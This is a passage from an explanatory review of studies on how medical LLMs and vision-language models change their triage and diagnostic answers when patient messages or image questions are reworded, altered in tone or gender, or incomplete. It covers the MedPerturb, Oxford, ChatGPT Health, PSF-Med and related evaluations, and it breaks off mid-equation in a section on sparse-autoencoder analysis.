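The researchers also removed all signs of gender and asked each model to guess whether the patient was male or female. The best model was right 55% of the time, barely better than chance. Yet the advice still differed between patients a model guessed were women and those it guessed were men. Gourabathina and colleagues conclude that a model's perception of gender influences its advice. But the illness could also influence the guess. GPT-4 recommended urgent action to none of the cancer patients it guessed were women, which would also happen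 if it tended to guess that patients with milder problems were women.

### Simulated conversations

In another part of the study, the researchers asked the models to diagnose 1,333 exam-style cases. The models received each case as a vignette, as a conversation with one or several questions, or as a summary of a conversation. GPT-4 played the patient and answered in short, tidy sentences, so these exchanges are weak evidence about real people talking to chatbots. The researchers left out the two changes of tone because clinicians had written the cases.

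The seven remaining alterations lowered accuracy by an average of 7.5 percentage points for vignettes, 6.9 for single-question conversations, 7.6 for longer ones and 7.2 for summaries. These four figures are nearly identical, although the paper describes the problem as "amplified" in conversation and MIT News repeats this.

Accuracy also fell by similar amounts whether the edit changed the gender or added a few spaces. Most of the cases came from MedQA, so the edits may have disrupted recall of memorised questions. That could explain both the similar losses and why overall accuracy did not fall on the patient messages.

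### The same messages in front of medical students

MedPerturb, the dataset from the second study, lets researchers compare models with people. It contains 800 texts. Fifty cancer messages and 50 Reddit posts each appear in their original form and in four altered versions: with the gender swapped, with the gender removed, in uncertain language and in colourful language. The dataset also includes 100 exam-style cases, each presented as a vignette, an AI-generated conversation and an AI-written summary.

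The human readers, described in the paper as clinicians, were 36 American medical students, about a third of them in their final year. Three students answered the three triage questions for each text, which produced 7,200 answers. No student saw two versions of the same case. GPT-4, Llama-3-70B, Llama-3-8B and a larger version of Palmyra-Med answered the same questions three times each, giving 28,800 answers in total.

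The models were much more cautious than the students, rarely recommending self-care at home and recommending a test or another resource for nearly everyone. The paper reports that changes in gender and style affected the models more, while AI-written conversations and summaries affected the students more. When students read a summary instead of the vignette, they recommended self-care over 30% more often and resources 20% less often.

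The students may have had good reason to change their minds about the summaries, since at least one changed the facts as well as the format. The original vignette describes a 45-year-old man with a rash on his face. The summary leaves out his age and sex, and adds that he has no known allergies, which the vignette never mentions.

The finding about gender and style depends on mutual information, which measures how much the answer to the original message reveals about the answer to the altered one. If $P(a,b)$ is the share of cases with answer $a$ before the change and $b$ after it, then

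$$\text{MI}=\sum_{a,b}P(a,b)\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

The researchers interpret higher mutual information between the answers before and after a rewrite as more stable advice. But mutual information is always low when nearly every patient gets the same answer. Suppose a model recommends home care for two patients out of 100, and for the same two after their messages are rewritten. Its mutual information is 0.10, using natural logarithms. Suppose students recommend home care for 50 of the 100, then change 20 of their answers, ten in each direction. Their mutual information is 0.19, so they appear more stable than the model, which changed no answers.

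The models in MedPerturb behaved much like the model in this example, so their low scores do not show that they were more sensitive than the students.

### The claim that clinicians were unaffected

MIT News reported that, in follow-up work, the same changes "don't affect the accuracy of human clinicians", and Medical Economics wrote that human physicians "were not affected by the same changes". The follow-up was probably MedPerturb, for which the team collected answers in April and May 2025.

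MedPerturb supports neither statement. The readers in the study were students, and the paper does not measure anyone's accuracy. It includes no typing errors, extra spaces, capitals or added exclamation marks, except where a rewrite in colourful language happened to use them. Colourful language also appears to have changed the students' advice a great deal.

Gourabathina and colleagues measured how often the majority of students agreed with the majority of models. The two majorities agreed about home care in 38% of cases for the original cancer messages and 94% for the colourful versions. All the models except Palmyra-Med almost never recommended home care to these patients, so most of the change in agreement must have come from the students. They seem to have recommended home care for roughly 60% of the original messages and hardly any of the colourful ones. Agreement also rose from 54%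 to 84% for the Reddit posts. Gourabathina and colleagues attribute these increases mainly to fewer recommendations of home care and more of resources.

The students may have been right to change their advice, since the rewrites had added content such as the question about the emergency room. If so, a model that changed its advice for the same reason was not making an error either.

### Physicians and newer models

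Gourabathina and colleagues ran a better test of the claim in 2026 for *Sense and Sensitivity*, recruiting ten physicians with an average of 12 years' experience. They counted the majority answer of three physicians to the original message as correct for both that message and its rewrites. On the original messages, GPT-4o matched that answer 91.7% of the time, and individual physicians matched it 90.5% of the time.

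Colourful language lowered accuracy by 10.1 percentage points for GPT-4o and 15.9 for Qwen2.5-32B. DeepSeek-R1-32B lost more than 12 points under every alteration. MedGemma-27B, a medical model from Google, was the least accurate on the original versions but never lost more than 3.6 points. The physicians' accuracy fell much less than GPT-4o's when the tone changed.

Some of those losses may be reasonable reactions to added content, because the correct answer was always based on the original message. The table therefore includes only cases in which the physicians' majority answer stayed the same. It shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged across changes of gender and tone.

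| | Manage at home | Visit a clinic | Use a resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1.4 |
| GPT-4o | −2.2 | −6.0 | −2.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −4.6 | −2.5 | −3.4 |
| MedGemma-27B | −3.7 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −0.7 | −12.5 | −19.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −6.9 | −16.3 | −15.6 |

The physicians' results in this table are stable largely because of how the researchers chose the cases. The models' losses are more informative, and they differ greatly between models. A clinic that replaced Qwen2.5 with MedGemma would remove most of the problem, but MedGemma is less accurate to begin with.

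The errors also went in a different direction from those that made news in 2025. The newer models tended to recommend care that patients didn't need, and many did so more often after a rewrite. This may be partly because the 2025 study extracted its answers from free-text advice, whereas MedPerturb asked for a yes or no and also found very cautious models. An altered message can therefore lead to missed care in one system and unnecessary visits in another.

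None of these five models is among the leading models of 2026. Chandak and colleagues tested newer models, but not on misspelt or emotional messages from patients.

### Gender and tone against an ordinary paraphrase

A model that changes its advice after a gender swap may be reacting to gender, or it may react to almost any edit. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Compared to What?* by comparing gender swaps with paraphrases as a control. DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers when they swapped the patient's gender in 919 MedQA cases, and 14.1% when they paraphrased one sentence instead. The difference was small enough to be due to chance.

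They then reanalysed the gender and style changes in MedPerturb, comparing each altered message with an LLM paraphrase of the original that changed about the same share of tokens. The alteration had a significantly larger effect than the paraphrase in only 5 of 120 statistical tests. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about six. The method can detect a real bias, since it found one when models guessed people's occupations from their biographies.

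MedPerturb's appendix contains a similar result. With the same patient message and the temperature set to zero, asking a model all three triage questions together instead of separately changed between 11% and 21% of its answers, depending on the model and the question.

The 2025 study did not test neutral paraphrases as a control, so much of its 7-point average may reflect sensitivity to any change in wording. A patient who receives worse advice because she wrote in capitals is harmed either way, but the remedy depends on the cause. Training a model to ignore gender or emotion would not fix a sensitivity to every kind of edit.

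Patients can be treated unequally even when flip rates are equal. Suppose a gender swap and a paraphrase each change 15 answers out of 100. If the paraphrase increases care for some patients and reduces it for others, but changing "he" to "she" always reduces it, women are worse off. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend testing the direction of changes as well as their number.

### When tone is clinical evidence

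One Reddit post in the 2025 study includes some emotions that are symptoms and others that are irrelevant. A 21-year-old woman lost consciousness, and her boyfriend saw her stiffen, convulse and start to turn blue. She woke exhausted and intensely anxious, and cried for no reason. A nurse practitioner told her that she had only fainted. She ends the post by saying that her family treats her as if she fakes illness, and begging for help.

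Her exhaustion and distress on waking are more typical of a seizure than of a faint, so a rewrite that removed them would lose clinical evidence. Her plea at the end is not evidence about the cause and should not affect the decision on whether she needs to see a specialist. A model that treated it as a sign of exaggeration would repeat the dismissal she is complaining about.

Hedging works in the same way. In "Should I maybe be concerned?" it only softens the question, but "I think I might have almost passed out" leaves it unclear whether the patient lost consciousness, and a doctor would want to ask.

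If someone who normally writes clearly sends a message full of typing errors, the cause could be a stroke, a serious infection or low blood sugar. A model given only that message cannot distinguish this patient from a careless typist or someone writing in a second language. It would need earlier messages for comparison, or its reply could include a question about whether the patient feels confused.

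Capitals and stray spaces should not change the advice, so they can be checked with an invariance test. Distress and doubt are often better suited to a directional expectation test, because they can justify more care or another question but rarely less care. The 5.9-point rise in wrong advice to stay at home after colourful rewrites is therefore harder to excuse than the 12.9-point total. An LLM can also answer a frightened patient more gently without changing its advice about whether she needs to be seen.

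## Members of the public describing symptoms to chatbots

Researchers who reword a message can try to keep every clinical fact in it, but two members of the public who describe the same illness to a chatbot will usually mention different facts as well as use different words. If the chatbot gives them different advice, the cause may be the wording or an important symptom that one of them left out.

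### The Oxford experiment

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when ordinary people decide what to tell a language model, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions ranging from a common cold to a brain haemorrhage. They revised each one until they agreed which of five next steps was right: self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions each scenario could suggest. The scenarios contained irrelevant details about the patient's life and medical history, so participants had to work out what to mention.

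Between August and October 2024, the researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each talked to a different LLM: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Participants then chose a next step and named the medical conditions that had influenced their choice. Each group supplied 600 responses.

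People who used an LLM named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group did so in more than 40%, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. LLM users chose the right next step in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about the same as the control group.

The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, which did much better at naming conditions. All figures in the table are percentages.

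| Model | Names a relevant condition, given the full scenario | Mentions a relevant condition when talking to a user | Chooses the right next step, given the full scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7 | 65.7 | 64.7 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2 | 67.0 | 48.8 |
| Command R+ | 90.8 | 73.2 | 55.5 |

On average, the models named a correct condition about 26 percentage points less often when users described the scenario to them than when they received it directly. Users' final answers included a correct condition at least 34 points less often than their conversations with the models did. The users' descriptions can only explain the first drop, and perhaps not all of it, because some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause. The second drop happened because users did not pick out the right suggestion. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation,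 and only about a third of them were correct.

Even when given every detail, the models chose the wrong next step 44% of the time, so incomplete descriptions also cannot explain all the bad advice about what to do next.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in seven of those the user mentioned more symptoms later. This sample does not show how many mistakes the incomplete messages caused. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprint from the *New York Times*, went further and reported that about half the time, mistakes appeared to result from "user error".

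When the researchers replaced the participants with patients simulated by GPT-4o, these named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. They also varied far less than people do. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right next step or none did. Conversations between two LLMs, like those in the 2025 study by Gourabathina and colleagues, are therefore a poor substitute for real patients' varied descriptions.

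### Two descriptions of one haemorrhage

One scenario involved a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed into the space around the brain that can kill quickly. Two participants described the scenario to GPT-4o and received opposite advice. The Star printed both exchanges, which the table summarises.

| | First user | Second user |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | "terrible" | "the worst headache ever" |
| Onset | Not mentioned | Sudden, mentioned twice |
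| Neck | Too stiff to look down | Stiff |
| Light | Hurts the eyes | Unbearable |
| Concentration | Not mentioned | Cannot concentrate |
| Question | None | Asks what to do |
| GPT-4o's explanation | Migraine or tension headache | Possible meningitis or brain haemorrhage |
| GPT-4o's advice | Rest in a dark, quiet room and consider a painkiller | Get emergency care |

Bean and colleagues present the pair as an extreme case of inconsistent responses to "semantically similar inputs". Bean told the *New York Times* that "very, very small words make very big differences". But the word "suddenly" is clinically important, because a severe headache that peaks within seconds or a minute is the classic sign of this kind of haemorrhage. The researchers note in their caption that only the second user mentioned the sudden onset.

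The second message contains at least one extra warning sign, so it does not mean the same thing as the first. GPT-4o's advice changed in the right direction, so the difference between the two answers is not in itself an error.

The first answer was still wrong. GPT-4o asked no questions and suggested a harmless cause, although a bad headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can mean a haemorrhage or meningitis, an infection around the brain. The first user's description of the neck was the more telling one, since doctors check for irritation around the brain by seeing whether the patient can bend their head forward. A doctor who read only this message would almost certainly ask how fast the pain had started and whether the patient had a fever, and would probably want the patient examined urgently whatever the answers.

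The wording may also have contributed to the contrast between the replies. Medical textbooks often describe this haemorrhage as the worst headache of the patient's life, and an LLM could have learned to react to that phrase more than to the symptoms it describes. A fair test would give GPT-4o a third message saying that a terrible headache "was at full strength within seconds", which conveys the sudden onset without the stock phrase. Each message would also need to be sent many times, because each participant saw only one reply and run-to-run variation could account for some of the contrast.

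News reports described the pair slightly differently from the transcripts. KIOS's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, a radio report from NPR, said that the chatbot told the first user to take aspirin, which can make bleeding worse, but in the transcript GPT-4o recommended only "over-the-counter pain relief".

### OpenAI's reply to the Oxford study

A spokesperson for OpenAI told the *New York Times* that the company had since withdrawn the model in the study and that its current models answer health questions significantly better. They cited internal data showing fewer errors in potentially urgent situations, and said current models were about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question.

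The point about age is fair, because GPT-4o was two years and several generations behind the leading models by late 2026. The 34.5% therefore does not measure what people get from ChatGPT now. The sixfold increase is harder to interpret without a starting figure. It could be a rise from 1% of conversations to 6%, or from 15% to 90%, and it does not measure whether the models ask about the right things.

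More recent models still miss some urgent cases. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a benchmark of questions about breathing problems, ChatGPT-5.5 gave advice that was not urgent enough in 4 of 50 responses to high-risk questions. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. Such benchmarks also don't test how people choose among a model's suggestions, which is where the Oxford participants had the most trouble. Improving the models' medical knowledge would only partly solve that problem.

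### Emergencies in ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Within days, a team at Mount Sinai in New York began testing its triage. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* that the chatbot rated 52% of emergencies as less urgent than they were.

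The team wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood test results. They then varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient had trouble getting care, and whether the message included a remark that played down or exaggerated the symptoms. This gave 16 variants of each of the 60 versions, or 960 responses. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department. Three physicians had set the correct level, or two adjacent levels where either was reasonable.

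The emergency department was the only correct answer for just four vignettes, which described two patients. One had worsening asthma, and the other had diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. The 52% is 33 of the 64 responses to these four vignettes.

| Emergency | Rated too low, symptoms only | Rated too low, with test results |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 15 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
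| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 0 of 16 | 5 of 16 |

The 52% figure therefore comes mostly from one man with asthma. The failure matters because he had used his rescue inhaler four times without relief, and in one reply ChatGPT Health identified a raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign of inadequate breathing and then discounted it. However, 52% does not estimate how often the system misses emergencies in general. In a supplementary test of stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), meningitis and a tear in the aorta, it sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses. Counting those with the original 64 would lower the share of missed emergencies to 17%.

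ChatGPT Health told patients with diabetic ketoacidosis to go to hospital in 27 of 32 responses, although Healthcare Brew (2026) reported that it did not. All five failures came when the message included blood results, some of which the replies described as reassuring.

### A friend's reassurance and a normal blood test

Some messages included a remark such as "My friend said it's nothing serious," which adds no symptom and is weak evidence of how ill someone is. These remarks had no significant effect in cases with one correct level of urgency. In borderline cases, the advice shifted in 32 of 240 responses with a remark, compared with 8 of 240 without one.

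Ramaswamy and colleagues emphasise that most of the shifts were towards less urgent care, but this was true of only 21 of the 40. Some of the remarks were false alarms, which would be expected to push the advice towards more urgent care. Of the 32 shifts with a remark, 30 stayed within the range the physicians considered acceptable. The remarks made borderline advice less stable, but there is little sign that they often made it unsafe.

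ChatGPT Health made a clearer error in responding to a message from a 27-year-old with suicidal thoughts. It can display a banner that directs users to a crisis line. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only the patient's symptoms and history, and in none when it also contained normal blood results. The blood results were clinical facts, but they gave no reason to omit the banner, because normal blood tests do not make a suicidal person safer.

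The effect of missing information is harder to judge in the case of a 24-year-old with a sore throat. When the message included a negative test for streptococcus, a common bacterial cause, ChatGPT Health always advised him to stay at home. Without the test result, it told him to see a doctor in 13 of 16 responses, often because he might need that test. These 13 responses were errors by the physicians' standard, since he was well enough to stay at home, but the change in advice was at least understandable because the two messages gave the model different evidence.

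### Does the test format explain the failures?

An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew that the design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold" and gave a misleading picture of real performance. Medical Economics reported OpenAI's more specific objection that it had built the product for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, whereas the test required an assessment from a single message. The Mount Sinai instructions did tell the model to choose a level even if it would normally ask for more information.

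Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that their test was, if anything, too easy, because their vignettes were complete and well organised. A system that fails with those is unlikely to do better with the partial accounts that real patients give. This argument is sound for a system that only reads, but one that can ask questions might recover what the patient left out, and the test did not allow questions.

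In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) first wrote their own asthma case and gave it to each of five models 50 times, 25 requiring a letter as the answer and 25 letting the model answer in its own words. Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the emergency department when it had to answer with a letter, but recommended emergency care every time in its own words. The same change raised GPT-5.2 from 4 correct answers to 25 and Gemini 3 Flash from 6 to 25. Two Claude models were correct every time in both formats.

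This apparently strong support for OpenAI did not hold when the researchers used the 60 original Mount Sinai vignettes. They had an LLM rewrite each vignette in the style of a patient while keeping the facts the same. A physician found that eight rewrites had altered the content or the urgency, so the researchers replaced them. Six models answered each version twice.

| Wording and answer format | Within the physicians' range, all 60 vignettes (%) | Emergencies rated too low (%) |
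|---|---|---|
| Original wording, choice of a letter | 81.8 | 17 |
| Patient's wording, choice of a letter | 84.4 | 21 |
| Patient's wording, free answer | 78.7 | 50 |

When the answer had to be a single letter, the patient's wording made little difference, and overall accuracy rose slightly. These are totals, so they may not show individual answers that changed in opposite directions. The answer format had a larger effect on emergencies, in the opposite direction from the first experiment. Every free-text answer scored as not urgent enough had told the patient to get care the same day. The four-level scale has no option for same-day care, so that advice was scored as "within 24 to 48 hours".

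OpenAI is therefore right that the answer format can change the result, but letting the models answer freely did not reliably improve their scores. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in their region, and the models they tested also answered only one message at a time. OpenAI's objection is weaker against the findings about the friend's remark and the blood tests, because the answer format was the same with and without the added text.

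### What people tell a machine

People may also give a chatbot less information than they would give a doctor. Moritz Reis and colleagues tested this in *Reduced Symptom Reporting Quality During Human-Chatbot Versus Human-Physician Interactions*, published in *Nature Health* in 2026. According to the German science news service idw, 500 participants wrote simulated reports about an unusual headache or flu-like symptoms, believing that either an AI chatbot or a human doctor would read them. The reports meant for the chatbot were less useful for medical assessment, according to Techno-Science's *Patients do not behave the same way with an AI*.

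The participants were not ill, and someone with a frightening headache might write more carefully. But the result suggests a weakness in tests that vary the style of a complete vignette. A model could pass all of them and still give bad advice to someone who leaves out when the headache began because they don't think a machine needs to know.

### Asking instead of guessing

Gunnar Bartsch, writing about the *Nature Health* study for the University of Würzburg, reports that the team recommends that developers show users examples of good symptom reports and program the AI to request missing details. Bean told the *New York Times* that chatbots should ask follow-up questions as doctors do. In CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, he asks whether it is up to users to know which symptoms to highlight or partly up to the model to ask the right questions.

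In the headache case, GPT-4o could have removed the main difference between the two users' accounts by asking the first user whether the pain came on suddenly. If the user had checked the scenario and said yes, both conversations would have contained the same decisive fact, and any remaining difference in the advice would have been much better evidence of sensitivity to wording.

A model can do something similar in a single reply by making its advice conditional, for example by telling the user to call an ambulance if the headache reached its peak within a minute. In Fraile Navarro's test, 60% of the free answers told patients to seek more urgent care depending on something they had to check or report. This protects a patient who forgot to mention a symptom, if they read the whole answer and interpret it correctly. The Oxford participants often failed to use correct suggestions well, so a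 direct question may be safer than a list of conditions.

There is little evidence that asking follow-up questions improves the final advice. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) reports that GPT-5 models are more likely to ask them, but not whether users fare better as a result. Older symptom checkers, such as Ada, work by asking a series of questions. In *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy of Ada Health and WebMD*, a 2023 study of 37 emergency department patients, Ada's triage was unsafe for 5 patients, compared with 8 for ChatGPT 4.0 and 15 for ChatGPT 3.5. The difference between Ada and ChatGPT 4.0 could be due to chance, and the two systems differ in far more than whether they ask questions.

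A chatbot can ask questions to get a missing fact, but this may not help if the model reacts to how the fact is phrased. In simulated conversations by Gourabathina and colleagues, surface changes lowered accuracy about as much as they did with complete vignettes, so there is no sign that asking questions makes a model less sensitive to such changes.

An experiment could directly test whether asking questions makes a chatbot's advice depend less on the user's first wording. It would use the first messages that many people wrote about one scenario, which the Oxford team has made public. One version of the chatbot would have to answer each message immediately, and another could first ask up to three questions, with the replies drawn from the full scenario. If asking reduces the dependence on wording, the second version's advice should vary less between messages and be right more often.

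Thomas Schenk, a doctor who spoke to Healthcare Brew, suggests that chatbots should err on the side of caution when a patient may have left something out. But ChatGPT Health already told 65% of the patients who could safely stay at home to get care they didn't need, and making it more cautious with everyone would add to that unnecessary care. A chatbot can distinguish a migraine from a haemorrhage by asking a question, but only if it identifies the headache as possibly dangerous. When the signs already justify emergency care, it should advise that before asking any questions.

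## Reworded questions about X-rays and pathology slides

*PSF-Med* gives the example of a vision-language model that receives the same X-ray twice and answers yes when asked about a "collapsed lung" but no when asked about a "pneumothorax". Only the question has changed, so new information about the patient cannot explain the different answers, as it might when two people describe the same headache to a chatbot, since they usually mention different facts. The two X-ray questions may still ask for slightly different things, so a tester has to check that they mean the same thing as carefully as for any other rewrite.

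### Six models and 92,000 paraphrases

The February 2026 version of *PSF-Med* has 19,748 questions about 5,534 chest X-rays. The X-rays come from two public collections, MIMIC-CXR from a hospital in Boston and PadChest from a hospital in Spain. GPT-4 wrote several paraphrases of each question, with instructions to preserve the clinical meaning. It substituted synonyms and changed sentence structure, formality, and quantifiers such as "any" and "significant".

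Two filters then removed unsuitable paraphrases. The first kept a paraphrase only if the cosine similarity between its embedding and the original question's was above 0.90. The second searched for phrases such as "rule out" and "absent", because "Is there an effusion?" and "Can an effusion be ruled out?" should get opposite answers. About 92,000 paraphrases remained, or 4.7 per question. Two people inspected 100 pairs to choose the 0.90 threshold, but nobody formally reviewed the rest.

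The main results count a question as flipped if at least one of its paraphrases changes the answer. This gives higher figures than the flip rate, which counts each paraphrase separately.

| Model | Questions with a flip, PadChest (%) | Questions with a flip, MIMIC-CXR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 9.9 | 8.1 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 26.8 | 9.3 |
| MedGemma-4B | 42.4 | 15.6 |
| CheXagent | 29.2 | 32.6 |
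| LLaVA-Rad | 58.2 | 35.9 |
| RadFM | 58.0 | 55.1 |

MedGemma comes in two sizes, with 4 billion (4B) and 27 billion (27B) parameters. All six models ran at temperature zero, so random sampling did not cause the flips. The largest model was the most consistent, but flip rates also depend on how many paraphrases each question has. On MIMIC-CXR, MedGemma-4B flipped on 12.4% of questions with three paraphrases and 18.2% of those with five.

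### Which rewordings caused flips

Synonyms, such as "enlarged heart" for "cardiomegaly", flipped the answer least often, in 6–8% of cases. Changes to sentence structure flipped it in 10–15%. What the paper calls changes in presence or absence framing flipped it most often, in 25–35%. The name is confusing because the paper's examples all ask about presence: "Is there X?" becomes "Is there any sign of X?" or "Can X be identified?"

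The order of these groups is more reliable than the percentages. For MedGemma-4B, the paper reports a rate of 7.2% for synonyms and higher rates for three other groups, but says only 4.8% of all paraphrases on MIMIC-CXR changed the answer. An average is very unlikely to be that far below most of the values it summarizes, so the two sets of figures probably measure different things.

Some of the paraphrases also changed the meaning of the question. A radiologist who sees a faint blur at the edge of a lung might answer no to "Is there an effusion?" and yes to "Is there any sign of an effusion?" Adding "significant" can turn a yes into a no, because a small effusion may not be significant. Among the examples of flips, one pair uses the ambiguous term "collapsed lung" for "pneumothorax", and another uses "lung collapse" for "atelectasis", in which part of a lung loses its air.

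Faulty paraphrases probably don't explain most of the flips, however. If a paraphrase had changed a question's meaning, several models would have tended to flip on it together. The average correlation between two models' flips was only 0.07, so most flips seem to come from quirks of the individual models.

### Consistent answers that ignore the image

A vision-language model can give consistent answers because it ignores the image. *PSF-Med* checked for this by replacing each X-ray with a blank image and, separately, with another patient's X-ray. The table shows the results for 2,499 questions about whether a finding was present.

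| Model | Same answer with a blank image (%) | Different answer with another patient's X-ray (%) | Questions with a flip (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 66.4 | 30.8 | 18.2 |
| MedGemma-27B | 85.0 | 19.6 | 9.4 |
| CheXagent | 71.2 | 26.4 | 28.1 |

MedGemma-27B was the most consistent of the three models, but its answers depended least on the image. This suggests that some of its consistency came from relying on the text of the questions. CheXagent does not fit this pattern, because it changed its answers most often yet depended on the image less than MedGemma-4B did.

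An unchanged answer does not prove that a model ignored the X-ray. If half of the patients have a finding, a model that reads every X-ray perfectly but answers no when the image is blank will give the same answer with and without the image for the other half. Swapping the X-rays of two healthy patients should not change the answer either. MedGemma-27B relied on text but was still the most accurate of the three models, at 74.8%.

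A further test supports a mixed explanation. When blank images replaced the X-rays, the share of presence questions with a flipped answer rose from 18.2% to 44.3% for MedGemma-4B and from 9.4% to 15.2% for MedGemma-27B. The X-rays had therefore made both models more consistent, especially the smaller one.

In pathology, *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* reports that SlideChat, an assistant for questions about microscope slides of tissue, answered 74.82% of 1,227 multiple-choice questions correctly with the slide and 74.41% without it. Giving it the wrong slide made no detectable difference. The LLM its developers started from scored 43.52% without a slide, and always choosing the most common answer letter would score 40.7%. SlideChat had therefore gained about 31 percentage points from patterns in its training questions.

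The researchers also ran a must-change test, replacing the correct option with "none of the above". SlideChat's score fell below 40.7%, so it usually chose one of the remaining wrong options.

SlideChat was nevertheless the most stable of the four systems when the study reworded its questions. Paraphrasing left accuracy unchanged but altered 8–23% of the answers. One of the four systems was an LLM that received no slides, so inconsistent answers don't always come from misreading an image. SlideChat changed a quarter of its answers when the researchers varied only the sentence introducing the question. The study doesn't report how often answers changed when the same question was repeated word for word, so some of the changes may be run-to-run variation.

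Leading commercial models can also answer many image questions from the text alone. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from six benchmarks, three of them medical. Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 kept on average 70–80% of their original accuracy. Part of this remaining accuracy comes from lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions, and some questions include a case history that legitimately points to the answer.

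Neither explanation accounts for the result of a second experiment in the same paper. The researchers trained a small text-only LLM on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, without the images. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat all the leading models tested and scored over 10% higher than radiologists on average. The wording of the questions must have contained clues to the answers.

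### Testing consistency and image use together

*Consistent but Dangerous* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) combines the two tests for each question. An answer is consistent if it stays the same under every paraphrase, and image-reliant if it changes when the image is removed.

| | Changes without the image | Same without the image |
|---|---|---|
| Same under every paraphrase | Ideal | Dangerous |
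| Changes under a paraphrase | Fragile | Worst |

LLaVA-Rad changed its answer on only 1.5% of 732 PadChest questions when they were reworded, but 98.5% of its answers were in the "dangerous" group. It answered 82.6% of the questions correctly, barely better than always answering yes, which was the correct answer to about 81% of them. A hospital that never tested the model without the images would have thought both its consistency and its accuracy were good. Across the models, answers in the "dangerous" group also tended to have high confidence, so a check for uncertain answers would have missed them.

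The 1.5% is hard to reconcile with the 58.2% that *PSF-Med* reports for the same model on X-rays from the same collection. The two papers used different sets of questions. *PSF-Med* also searched the model's written reply for words such as "present" and "absent", while *Consistent but Dangerous* compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". A flip rate may therefore depend heavily on how the tester extracts the answer.

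Across ten combinations of model and dataset, those with fewer flips had more "dangerous" answers (correlation −0.89). Part of this correlation follows from the definition, because only a consistent answer can count as "dangerous". A model that flips on 82% of questions can therefore give "dangerous" answers to at most 18%. A fairer measure of image use is the share of all answers, consistent or not, that stay the same without the image.

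The label "ideal" is also too favorable. On PadChest, MedGemma-4B answered only 6.2% of the questions in that group correctly. Its answers depended on the image, but it usually misinterpreted the image.

The choice of replacement image also matters. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) compares the real image with a blank image, the same image with its pixels shuffled, no image, and a similar image chosen by software. The similar image is probably the hardest test, because the model has to detect a clinical difference and not just a missing picture.

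### Finding a feature behind the flips

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, looked inside MedGemma-4B for the cause of the flips. They first built FlipBank, a collection of 158 pairs of questions in which rewording changed the model's answer. A pair qualified only if the model clearly answered yes to one question and no to the other, and the questions' embeddings had a similarity above 0.95.

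They measured how strongly the model favoured yes with the margin

$$m=\log p(\text{yes})-\log p(\text{no})$$

which is positive when yes is more probable and negative when no is. For one X-ray, "Is there pleural effusion?" gave a margin of 8.75, so yes was about 6,000 times as probable as no. "Is pleural fluid present?" gave −0.625, so no was nearly twice as probable as yes. Pleural effusion is fluid around the lung, so both questions ask about the same thing.

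MedGemma-4B has 34 layers, and each one represents a token as a list of 2,560 numbers. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, because the model combines many kinds of information in the same list. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that converts the list into a much longer set of numbers, called features, then reconstructs the original list from them. Its training keeps most features at zero for any given token, which encourages each feature to represent one thing. *Position* (2025) calls a feature interpretable if its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept.

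The researchers used an autoencoder with 16,384 features, of which about 70 to 80 were active at a time. Google had trained it on the general model underlying MedGemma, but it also reconstructed MedGemma's internal activations almost perfectly. The researchers compared the features for the two wordings at layer 17. In the pleural effusion case, Feature 3818 was 0 for the first question and 268 for the second.

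This difference could have been a side effect of the rewording, so they tested it with activation patching. In this technique, a researcher changes a number inside the model while it is processing a question, lets the remaining layers run as usual, and checks whether the output changes. If $h$ is the list of numbers for the second question, $\Delta f$ the change in the feature and $d$ the direction in which the feature shifts the list, the patched list is

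$$h_{\text{patched}}=h-\Delta f\,d$$

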